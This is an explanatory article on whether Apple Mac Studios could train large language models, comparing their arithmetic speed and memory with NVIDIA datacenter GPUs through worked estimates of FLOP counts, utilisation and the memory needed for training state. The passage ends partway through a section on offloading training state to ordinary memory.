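# Training large language models on Macs, and why frontier training uses datacenter GPU clusters

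## What training a language model involves, and which Macs are in question

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers train them in datacenters on thousands of chips designed for the purpose, and a single training run can take months. Apple sells a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with enough memory to hold some very large models that have already been trained. Whether Mac Studios could also do the training, alone or in large numbers, depends on what training involves.

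### One gradient step

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its parameters in layer after layer of multiplication and addition to calculate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the predictions are good.

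Each of these small changes is a gradient step. It begins with a batch, a set of passages from the training text.

In the forward pass, the chip runs the batch through the model and compares the prediction at every position with the token that actually comes next. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The program averages the loss over all the tokens in the batch and keeps intermediate results from the layers for the next stage.

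The backward pass calculates, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The chip does this by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back through the layers. Together these rates form the gradient, so a model with 671 billion parameters has a gradient of 671 billion numbers.

The weight update comes last. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new parameters, and the plainest one moves each parameter *w* a short way against its gradient *g*:

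*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. Large language models usually need something more elaborate. Adam, for years the standard choice, keeps two running averages for every parameter, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square:

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

It then changes the parameter by roughly −*ηm*/√*v*. The averaging reduces the noise from individual batches, and dividing by √*v* keeps parameters with large gradients from moving much further than the rest. The machine has to store two extra numbers, *m* and *v*, for each parameter throughout the run. After the update, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.21, and the loss on that token would fall to 1.56.

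Training repeats this step with a new batch each time. A large run uses batches of millions of tokens and takes many thousands of steps. The steps must run in order because each forward pass needs the weights from the previous update, but several machines can share the work within a step. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* (2026), a developer talk about the company's machine-learning software, explains the simplest method, in which every Mac holds a copy of the model and computes gradients for its own batch. The Macs then average their gradients so that all the copies receive the same update. This exchange happens at every step, over the cables that join the machines.

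### Running, fine-tuning and pretraining

People who say a Mac can handle a huge model nearly always mean that it can run one. Running a trained model, called inference, requires only forward passes. It computes no gradients, uses no optimizer, and leaves the weights unchanged.

Macs have a reputation for running large language models well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Mac Studios. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that on four Mac Studios the model generates more than 36 tokens per second, which is well above normal reading speed. Even a single previous-generation Mac Studio could run GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at up to 17 tokens per second, according to MacStories' *The Potential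 of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS*.

Part of the explanation is that users of large models commonly round each weight to about four bits, while training usually uses sixteen. Muse Spark Open takes up about 493 GB in four-bit form, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Working memory makes the total slightly too large for one 512 GB machine. Training can use low-precision numbers for some of its arithmetic, but it also has to keep a more precise copy of the weights, because a single update is often too small to change a four-bit weight.

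Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters. To generate one token, the computer has to read those 42 billion parameters from memory once. At four bits each, they take up about 21 GB, which the newest Mac Studio can read in under 20 milliseconds. The computer does little arithmetic on each parameter, so memory speed determines how fast it generates text.

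Training, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic speed, because thousands of tokens go through the weights together and the chip uses each weight it fetches for many multiplications. Inference has a similar phase. Writing about an experiment by the company EXO, the software developer Simon Willison notes that arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads a prompt, whose tokens are all processed at once, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the reply. EXO compared NVIDIA's small DGX Spark desktop with a Mac Studio using the M3 Ultra, the Mac Studio's top chip until this year. The Mac had three times the memory bandwidth but about a quarter of the arithmetic speed. Pretraining is much more like reading a prompt than writing a reply, with a backward pass added. The M5 Ultra has narrowed the gap in arithmetic speed, by up to 4.3 times at peak on Apple's figures, but a fast reply from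 a Mac still reflects its memory bandwidth and is very little evidence of its arithmetic speed.

Fine-tuning is closer to training a model from scratch. It uses the full gradient step, but it starts with a working model and trains it on a small, specialised set of text, such as a company's support tickets. It often leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, a method known as LoRA. Apple's talk shows this on Macs with Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters. One M3 Ultra processed about 180 tokens per second, and four processed about 600. At the higher rate, fine-tuning on ten million tokens would take under five hours, which is practical.

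Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has to learn everything, from grammar to chemistry, from the training text. That takes trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a well-documented Chinese model, was trained on 14.8 trillion, which would take about 780 years at 600 tokens per second. The comparison is rough. Apple's demonstration used an older chip and small batches, so a Mac may be able to train faster, but a 9-billion-parameter model needs far less computation per token than DeepSeek-V3. Still, the gap is so large that fine-tuning a model on a Mac in an afternoon doesn't show that a Mac could pretrain one.

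Apple mostly observes the distinction in its marketing. When Apple (2026) launched the current Mac Studio, it promised that a cluster of four would deliver up to three times the inference speed of one. Its training benchmark used a single machine and a tool in the film-effects program Nuke that trains small image networks. Apple also said, correctly, that its software lets developers "run, train, and fine-tune models" on a Mac, but it didn't say how large those models could be.

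### The Mac Pro and the Mac Studio

Many people would think first of the Mac Pro, because it was Apple's expandable tower. The 2019 version had an Intel processor and took AMD Radeon modules and other graphics cards, according to Apple's *PCIe cards you can install in your Mac Pro (2019)*. In June 2023, Apple (2023) moved the tower to its own M2 Ultra chip, with up to 192 GB of memory at 800 GB/s, six open expansion slots and two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports. Apple never updated it again and was still selling the 2023 model for $6,999 when it withdrew the Mac Pro in late March 2026, after nearly twenty years by the count in MacRumors' *Apple Discontinued More Than Just the Mac Pro This Month*. It has no plans for a successor, as it confirmed in 9to5Mac's *Apple discontinues the Mac Pro with no plans for future hardware*. Apple gave no reason. BGR's *Apple Just Discontinued The Iconic Mac Pro*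 points to the price, the neglect and the arrival of a way to link several Macs by cable, which is plausible but remains a guess.

The 2023 Mac Pro's slots could not be used to add graphics cards for training. Apple's *PCIe cards you can install in your Mac Pro (2023)* states that the machine supports no graphics processor besides the one inside the M2 Ultra. Apple did permit Ethernet and fibre cards, and left it to the card's manufacturer to supply a macOS driver where one was needed. Two of the slots had sixteen lanes of fourth-generation PCIe, the standard connection for such cards, and each could move about 32 GB/s in each direction, some 25 times what one of the built-in Ethernet ports could carry. Given the right drivers, a group of Mac Pros could therefore have had a respectable network, but each machine would still have been limited to the computing power of its 2023 chip.

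External graphics cards have since become possible on Macs with Apple's own chips. Tiny Corp, the company behind the neural-network framework tinygrad, announced in 2026 that Apple had approved its drivers for AMD and NVIDIA cards, according to heise online's *First eGPU drivers for Apple Silicon Macs*. The cards connect through a Thunderbolt or USB4 port and work only for AI software. tinygrad's *TinyGPU* describes the setup, which requires the tinygrad framework. Training done this way runs on the NVIDIA or AMD chip, with the Mac as host, so it shows little about what Apple's hardware can do.

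That leaves the Mac Studio, a box about 20 centimetres square and less than 10 centimetres high. Apple announced the version with the M5 Ultra chip on 25 August 2026. It has up to 512 GB of unified memory, which the main processor and the GPU share, with a bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, typically a few dozen gigabytes at most, and a model that does not fit in it runs very slowly. Apple's *Mac Studio* lists the 512 GB option only for the chip with all 80 GPU cores. It also lists six Thunderbolt 5 ports, one 10-gigabit Ethernet port and a maximum continuous power of 480 watts.

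Macs with large amounts of memory have become expensive. The Mac Studio with 512GB of memory starts at $22,299, with the first orders due between late November and early December 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). The M3 Ultra model with the same amount of memory cost $9,499 in March 2025, before a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

NVIDIA's H100, a datacenter accelerator released in 2022, has 80 GB of memory, less than a sixth of what the largest Mac Studio holds. But it reads that memory almost three times as fast, at about 3.35 TB/s, and does matrix arithmetic several times faster. H100s are also usually used together. A standard server contains eight, connected by links of 900 GB/s per chip, and each chip has its own 400-gigabit network connection to other servers. NVIDIA's later GB300 NVL72 extends the fast links to 72 chips in one rack,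 each with 288 GB of memory at about 8 TB/s. The largest Mac Studio therefore has more memory than any one of these chips, but less than the servers and racks that datacenters buy.

### Four versions of the question

"Could Macs train a large language model?" means different things depending on how many Macs there are and how they are connected. With one Mac, only its arithmetic speed and memory matter. A few Macs on a desk, linked by Thunderbolt cables, have more of both, but they must also exchange data at every gradient step. A warehouse with many thousands of Macs could in theory match a datacenter's total arithmetic speed, but its practicality would depend on how many machines can usefully work on the same step, how often one fails, and how much the hardware and electricity cost. The last possibility is to use Macs already in homes and offices, connected over the internet, where a typical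 connection is hundreds of times slower than a Thunderbolt cable.

One example is a cluster of four Mac Studios, each with the M5 Ultra and 512 GB of memory. Apple's developer talk also used a cluster of four, with a cable from each machine to every other. The four machines cost $89,196 at the starting price and have about 2 TB of memory in total.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good first target for these machines because its developers published the weights and an account of the training. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It came out in December 2024, and newer open models have overtaken it. If four Macs could pretrain it in a reasonable time, they would produce a model about two years behind the frontier.

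The second target is a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. This is roughly the outside estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and around 150 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. xAI has not published the true figure, so the target represents a scale of training more than a particular model.

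## How many operations the model needs and how fast a Mac performs them

A first estimate of a training run's duration is the number of operations it requires divided by the number the machines perform each second. Engineers count operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), usually in trillions (TFLOP/s).

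### Six operations per parameter per token

Almost all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying each layer's inputs by that layer's weights. Each weight *w* connects one input *x* to one output *y*. For each token in the forward pass, the chip multiplies *w* by *x* and adds the product to a running total for *y*, so each weight requires two operations per token.

The backward pass costs twice as much. Suppose the chip has already worked out *δ*, the rate at which the loss changes with *y*. It then needs the same rate for *x*, because *x* came out of the previous layer and the calculation has to continue there. The weight contributes *wδ* to that rate, which takes one multiplication and one addition to a total. The chip also needs the rate for the weight itself. This is *xδ*, summed over all the tokens in the batch, and it takes another multiplication and another addition.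 That makes four operations in the backward pass and six altogether. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, the total *C* is about

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used the same rule in its paper and got 3.14 × 10²³. A model the size of the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would need 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on 30 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as much.

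The rule leaves out some smaller operations. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the passage, and part of that work involves no weights. That part added less than 3% for GPT-3, which read passages of 2,048 tokens, though the share grows with the length of the passage. The optimizer performs perhaps a dozen operations on each parameter, but only once per gradient step, after millions of tokens have gone through. Researchers therefore use the simple rule for most purposes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, applies it to INTELLECT-1 in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The model has ten billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² FLOP.

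For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, *N* has to be the number of active parameters. Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, the experts, plus one that every token uses. A small component called a router picks eight of the 256 for each token. The chip never multiplies that token by the weights of the other 248, so they cost nothing in the forward pass. They had no effect on the prediction either, which means the backward pass can skip them too. Another token in the same batch may use a different eight, and over a long run every expert gets its share of training. But each token still costs only six operations for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses:

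6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would make the estimated number of operations 18 times too high. The model has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token. It still took ten times as much compute to train because it was trained on about fifty times as much text.

### Estimates for the largest runs

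Most leading developers keep the size of their models and training sets secret, so outsiders have to estimate the training compute. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* describes three ways to do this. Where a developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch AI uses the rule, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the run.

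Where it had neither, Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores. It plotted the scores of models with known training compute against that compute, then read off the amount that matched the other model's scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

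As recently as September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The New York Times journalist Aatish Bhatia has since estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, more than fifty million times the total for the first GPT model in 2018 (Bhatia, 2026, also published in Italian as *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*).

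NVIDIA's disclosures about the hardware are consistent with that number. *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング* (今泉, 2026), a Japanese blog post, quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on roughly 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform about 2,500 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that rate, 100,000 chips would need just under four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, or about two months with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, but either duration is normal for a large run.

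Not every leading model needs this much. In early December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released during the year, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. In a reply, the commentator Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series and now thinks it was about a quarter of that.

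So even outsiders who follow the subject closely can easily make estimates that are wrong by a factor of two to four. The second target for the Macs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about half the newest estimate for the largest run and at least five times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed.

### Peak speed and the length of the numbers

The M3 Ultra's GPU has 80 cores, each with 128 units that can each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At about 1.38 billion cycles per second, its peak speed is 28.3 TFLOP/s. The M2 Ultra in the last Mac Pro has 76 GPU cores and peaks at about 27 TFLOP/s.

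These are speeds for 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Neural networks need much less precision for most of their multiplications. A 16-bit number has two or three significant digits, and an 8-bit number has about one. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers, but added up the products at higher precision.

The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so several 16-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory.

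Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, use much less of the chip's time and power for moving data and decoding instructions than ordinary GPU units do. An ordinary unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a total in each instruction. A matrix unit multiplies every row of one small block of numbers by every column of another in a single instruction. With four-by-four blocks, it reads 32 numbers and performs 64 multiplications, so it uses each number four times.

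NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs have had matrix units since 2017, but the GPUs in Apple's Ultra chips had none until the M5 Ultra. This gap matters far more than the difference in ordinary arithmetic speed, as the peak speeds below (in TFLOP/s) show.

| Chip | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 Ultra (2023 Mac Pro) | 27 | about 27 | no faster mode |
| M3 Ultra (2025 Mac Studio) | 28 | about 28 | no faster mode |
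| M5 Ultra (2026 Mac Studio) | – | about 122 | – |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | about 80 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

The NVIDIA figures for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers are for ordinary, or "dense", matrices. Its brochures often print figures twice as high, which apply only when half of the weights are zero, arranged in a certain pattern. The B300 figures are for the version in the GB300 rack, and the same chip in a standard server is around a tenth slower.

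The H100 is only 2.4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra with 32-bit numbers, but 35 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. *Profiling Apple Silicon Performance for ML Training* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect on slightly older hardware, timing the multiplication of large matrices on NVIDIA workstation and gaming cards and on Macs with M2 chips. At 32 bits, the Macs were a little slower than NVIDIA cards of similar rated speed. Switching to 16 bits made the NVIDIA cards much faster, while the Macs gained only 20–30% with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and almost nothing with the more widely used PyTorch. In a test of the calculations used in the backward pass, 16-bit numbers made the NVIDIA cards five to six times as fast and the Macs about twice as fast.

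Feng and colleagues recommended that Apple add dedicated 16-bit hardware. The M5 generation has it in the Neural Accelerator inside each GPU core. Creative Strategies' *M5 Apple Silicon* compares these units to NVIDIA's tensor cores, and Apple's *Accelerate your machine learning workloads with the M5 and A19 GPUs* describes them as useful for both training and inference.

The M5 Ultra's speed is less certain. Apple announced "peak AI compute" up to 4.3 times that of the M3 Ultra, but gave no figure in TFLOP/s. Multiplying the M3 Ultra's 28.3 TFLOP/s by 4.3 gives about 122. An early test of the same kind of core in the iPhone's A19 chip reached about 1.5 TFLOP/s per core in 16-bit matrix multiplication, so 80 such cores would reach 120. This is only a rough check because the two chips' clock speeds may differ, but 122 seems a reasonable figure to use. At that speed, the M5 Ultra would be about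 an eighth as fast as an H100 and a twentieth as fast as a B300 at 16 bits.

The gap is probably wider at 8 bits. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic can make the H100 and B300 up to twice as fast, but there is no reliable figure for the M5 Ultra's speed with the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek used, so developers can't count on a similar gain from Macs.

### Why chips run below their peak speed

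No training run reaches the peak speed of its chips. The share it reaches is called its utilisation. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. DeepSeek's utilisation can be calculated from the 2.664 million GPU hours it reported for pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time works out to about 343 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the chip's peak at 16 bits, or 17% of its peak at 8 bits.

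Some of the loss is unavoidable. Between the large matrix multiplications, a model does a lot of light arithmetic, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, and the chip mostly waits for memory during these steps. The optimizer also has to read and rewrite every parameter and its running averages while doing very little arithmetic on each. When the matrices are small, parts of the matrix units are idle. When memory is short, engineers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass, which keeps the chip busy with operations that the rule doesn't count. In a cluster, machines also wait for one another.

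A GPU runs a series of small programs called kernels, and the main processor has to start each one. Feng and colleagues found that starting a kernel took about 0.15 milliseconds on an M2 Ultra and 0.006 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. If a training step started 1,000 kernels one after another, the delays would add up to about 0.15 seconds on the Mac and 0.006 seconds on the NVIDIA card. They also found that under PyTorch the Macs kept loading data into memory piece by piece during training, while the NVIDIA cards loaded nearly all of it at the start. Overheating wasn't a problem.

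Overall, Feng and colleagues advised users to expect a Mac to train three to four times more slowly than an NVIDIA GPU of similar price. In one of their tests, better software closed much of the gap. Using MLX and 32-bit numbers, the M2 Ultra took 2.71 seconds for one training pass on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The A6000 took 2.77 seconds, although its rated speed was over 40% higher. This test is close to the best case for the Mac because the A6000 wasn't using 16-bit numbers.

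Apple's fine-tuning demonstration provides another check, on a newer chip and a larger model. Apple trained Qwen 3.5 on WikiSQL, a collection of short questions paired with database queries, with each Mac processing four examples at a time. Training ran at 180 tokens per second on one M3 Ultra and 600 on four.

Because the demonstration used LoRA, the nine billion original weights stayed fixed and the Macs didn't need to calculate gradients for them. That removes two of the six operations per parameter, so one Mac performed at most

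4 × (9 × 10⁹) × 180 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is 23% of the M3 Ultra's peak, and the four Macs together reached 19% of theirs. A serious pretraining run would use longer texts and larger batches, so it could probably do better, but it would have to reach about twice these percentages to match what Meta achieved on thousands of H100s.

The M5 Ultra may fall further short of its peak speed than the M3 Ultra does. Its arithmetic is up to 4.3 times as fast as the M3 Ultra's, but its memory is only 1.5 times as fast, so the stages limited by memory speed take up a larger part of each training step. Apple's benchmarks are consistent with this. The M5 Ultra is up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra at processing prompts, but only up to 3.3 times as fast at training image networks in Nuke.

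### Four Macs, and 1.2 million

Suppose, generously, that the M5 Ultras in the four-Mac cluster do run at 40% of their peak. Together they perform

4 × (122 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.95 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 530 years. At the 19% that Apple's four Macs reached in the demonstration, they would take about 1,100 years.

That is longer than the 780 years that the demonstration's speed implied, even though the M5 Ultra is a much faster chip. The estimate is longer because pretraining DeepSeek-V3 takes about six times as many operations per token as fine-tuning the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA. Even at 100% utilisation, the four machines would take more than 200 years to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

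For comparison, DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 GPUs in under two months. The table below shows how long the four Macs would need to train models of different sizes, and how many Macs could do the same arithmetic in 100 days, assuming 40% utilisation throughout.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Four M5 Ultras | M5 Ultras for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 size, 30 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 16 days | 1 |
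| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 51 years | 750 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 530 years | 7,800 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,400 years | 50,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6,200 years | 90,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 16,000 years | under 240,000 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 81,000 years | 1.2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | 160,000 years | 2.4 million |

A model the size of GPT-2 is well within reach of four Macs, and GPT-3 is already far out of it.

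Completing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires a sustained rate of about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. One M5 Ultra at 40% utilisation supplies 4.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the run would need about 1.2 million of them. At the same utilisation, it would need about 146,000 H100s or about 58,000 B300s.

Apple could probably build 1.2 million Mac Studios. Market researchers estimate that it ships more than 20 million Macs a year, so this would be around 5% of a year's output. Very few of the Macs it ships are Mac Studios with the largest chip, but Apple could expand production of that chip if someone placed a large enough order. The memory shortage would make it hard to give each machine 512 GB, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that much memory.

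The Macs' total speed wouldn't be unusual either. AI companies often measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same speed. Using the 16-bit figures, 1.2 million M5 Ultras equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known AI datacenter, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million, or ten times as many, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026.

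Counting operations rules out pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on four Macs, but not on 7,800, and it doesn't rule out training a model the size of Grok 4 on 1.2 million. The 7,800 and 1.2 million figures come from simple division, which assumes that each Mac has enough memory for its part of the model and that training time falls in proportion to the number of Macs.

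## Whether the model fits in memory while it is trained

Two Mac Studios have enough memory to run a four-bit copy of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Training the model in the usual way would fill the memory of 26 Mac Studios, because training needs far more memory than a four-bit copy of the weights takes up.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A machine that trains a model has to hold the weights, the gradient, the optimizer's running averages and the activations, which are the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. The memory needed for everything except the activations depends only on the number of parameters. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) added up this memory for mixed-precision training, in which the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but updates the weights in 32 bits. A byte is eight bits, so the count in bytes is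 as follows.

| What the machine holds | Length | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient | 16 bits | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weights | 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average *m* | 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average *v* | 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

The second copy of the weights is kept in 32 bits because small updates would be lost in 16. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If the optimizer adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, no matter how many times this is repeated. In 32 bits, the next number after 1 is about 1.0000001, so the small changes accumulate.

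The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 3 GB as 16-bit weights but needs 24 GB for training, or 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. Engineers still use the 16-byte rule, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts it as its convention.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a Mac with 512 GB of memory can hold the training state of 32 billion parameters, and four can hold 128 billion. Both figures are upper limits, since they leave no room for activations or macOS. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need about 10.7 TB, which would nearly fill 21 of these Macs. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed for training state, because the machines must store weights, gradients and running averages for every expert.

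According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek kept the precise weights and the gradients in 32 bits but stored Adam's two averages in 16, and saw no loss of quality. That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 8.1 TB, which 16 Macs could hold. Storing an 8-bit working copy of every weight would raise the total to 8.7 TB and require 18 Macs, but software can instead make that copy one layer at a time.

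*Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a recipe that uses even less memory, with two bytes per parameter for the precise weights, one for the gradient, one for *m* and two for *v*. At six bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need 4.0 TB and just fit on eight Macs. The four-Mac cluster has only about three bytes per parameter, and a 16-bit copy of the weights takes two of them.

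### How activations grow

The activations depend on how much text the machine processes at once. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for a standard model that stores them as 16-bit numbers. Each layer needs about

*sbh*(34 + 5*as*/*h*) bytes

where *s* is the number of tokens in a passage, *b* is the number of passages, *h* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and *a* is the number of attention heads, the separate sets of comparisons that a layer makes between tokens. The 34 comes mostly from the inputs to each matrix multiplication, which the backward pass needs again. The other term comes from the table of comparisons between every token and every other, so it grows with the square of the passage length.

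GPT-3 has 96 layers, with 96 attention heads in each layer, and represents each token by 12,288 numbers. For one passage of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 275 GB. Two such passages would take about 550 GB, more than a Mac's entire memory, and a single passage twice as long would take about 940 GB.

No developer stores all of this. A machine can work through a batch a few passages at a time and add up the gradients, so it never has to store activations for the millions of tokens in a full batch. It can save more memory by discarding some activations and recalculating them in the backward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues did this for the attention comparisons, which take a lot of space but little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this saves 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% to the operations. FlashAttention, now a standard way to program the attention step, also avoids storing the full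 table of comparisons.

The most drastic version keeps only the input to each layer, which cuts the 275 GB to about 5 GB. The chip then has to repeat the whole forward pass, so it performs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30–40% increase in training time. This is a poor choice for a Mac, which usually has spare memory but limited computing speed.

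The extra memory helps most with long passages. In *Towards Training Private LLMs*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum memory for fine-tuning a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with 32-bit numbers and a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. Passages of 512 tokens need 65–78 GiB, depending on how many the machine processes at once (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). A single passage of 16,384 tokens needs 215 GiB, far more than one H100 has. Using one M3 Ultra with 512 GB, they fine-tuned the model on passages of up to 17,408 tokens.

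Training always wastes some memory, because it constantly claims and releases blocks of different sizes, leaving gaps too small to use. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) puts the typical loss at 5–30%. An engineer would therefore plan for well under 32 billion parameters per Mac.

### Ways to need less

If every Mac holds a complete copy of the model and its optimizer state, four Macs can't train a larger model than one can. ZeRO, a method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplicates by assigning each machine a share, or shard, of this data. If four Macs divide only the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter, each needs seven bytes per parameter in total, and the largest possible model grows from 32 to 73 billion parameters. Dividing the gradients too raises the limit to 93 billion. Dividing the working weights as well raises it to 128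 billion but increases traffic between the machines.

Zhang and Su analyzed a hypothetical setup for DeepSeek-V3 that already splits the model among many GPUs. Each GPU would still need 81.5 GB for its part of the training state, slightly more than an H800 has. Full sharding reduces this to 9.7 GB, mainly by removing duplicates of data that 32 groups of GPUs had each been holding. Four Macs have far fewer duplicates to remove, and sharding cannot shrink the single copy that remains.

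An 8-bit optimizer stores each of Adam's two running averages in one byte, which cuts the total memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 10. At that size, one Mac can hold about 51 billion parameters and four can hold about 205 billion. Some newer optimizers, such as Muon, keep one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two.

Adapters such as LoRA save much more memory, but they are a tool for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original model's matrices and adds a correction to each, stored as two thin matrices whose product is the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 have 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many, and only these need gradients and optimizer state. The frozen weights take two bytes each, or half a byte if rounded to four bits. DeepSeek-V3 in 16 bits would occupy 1.3 TB of the four Macs' 2 TB, leaving about 700 GB for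 the adapters and activations. The cluster therefore has enough memory to fine-tune the model with LoRA, though not to pretrain it. LoRA is of little use for pretraining because the model starts with random weights, which contain nothing worth adapting.

### Training from ordinary memory or disk

A GPU server also has ordinary memory attached to its main processor. This memory is slower than the GPU's own but much larger and cheaper. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) moved part of the training state there, so a single GPU could train models ten times larger.

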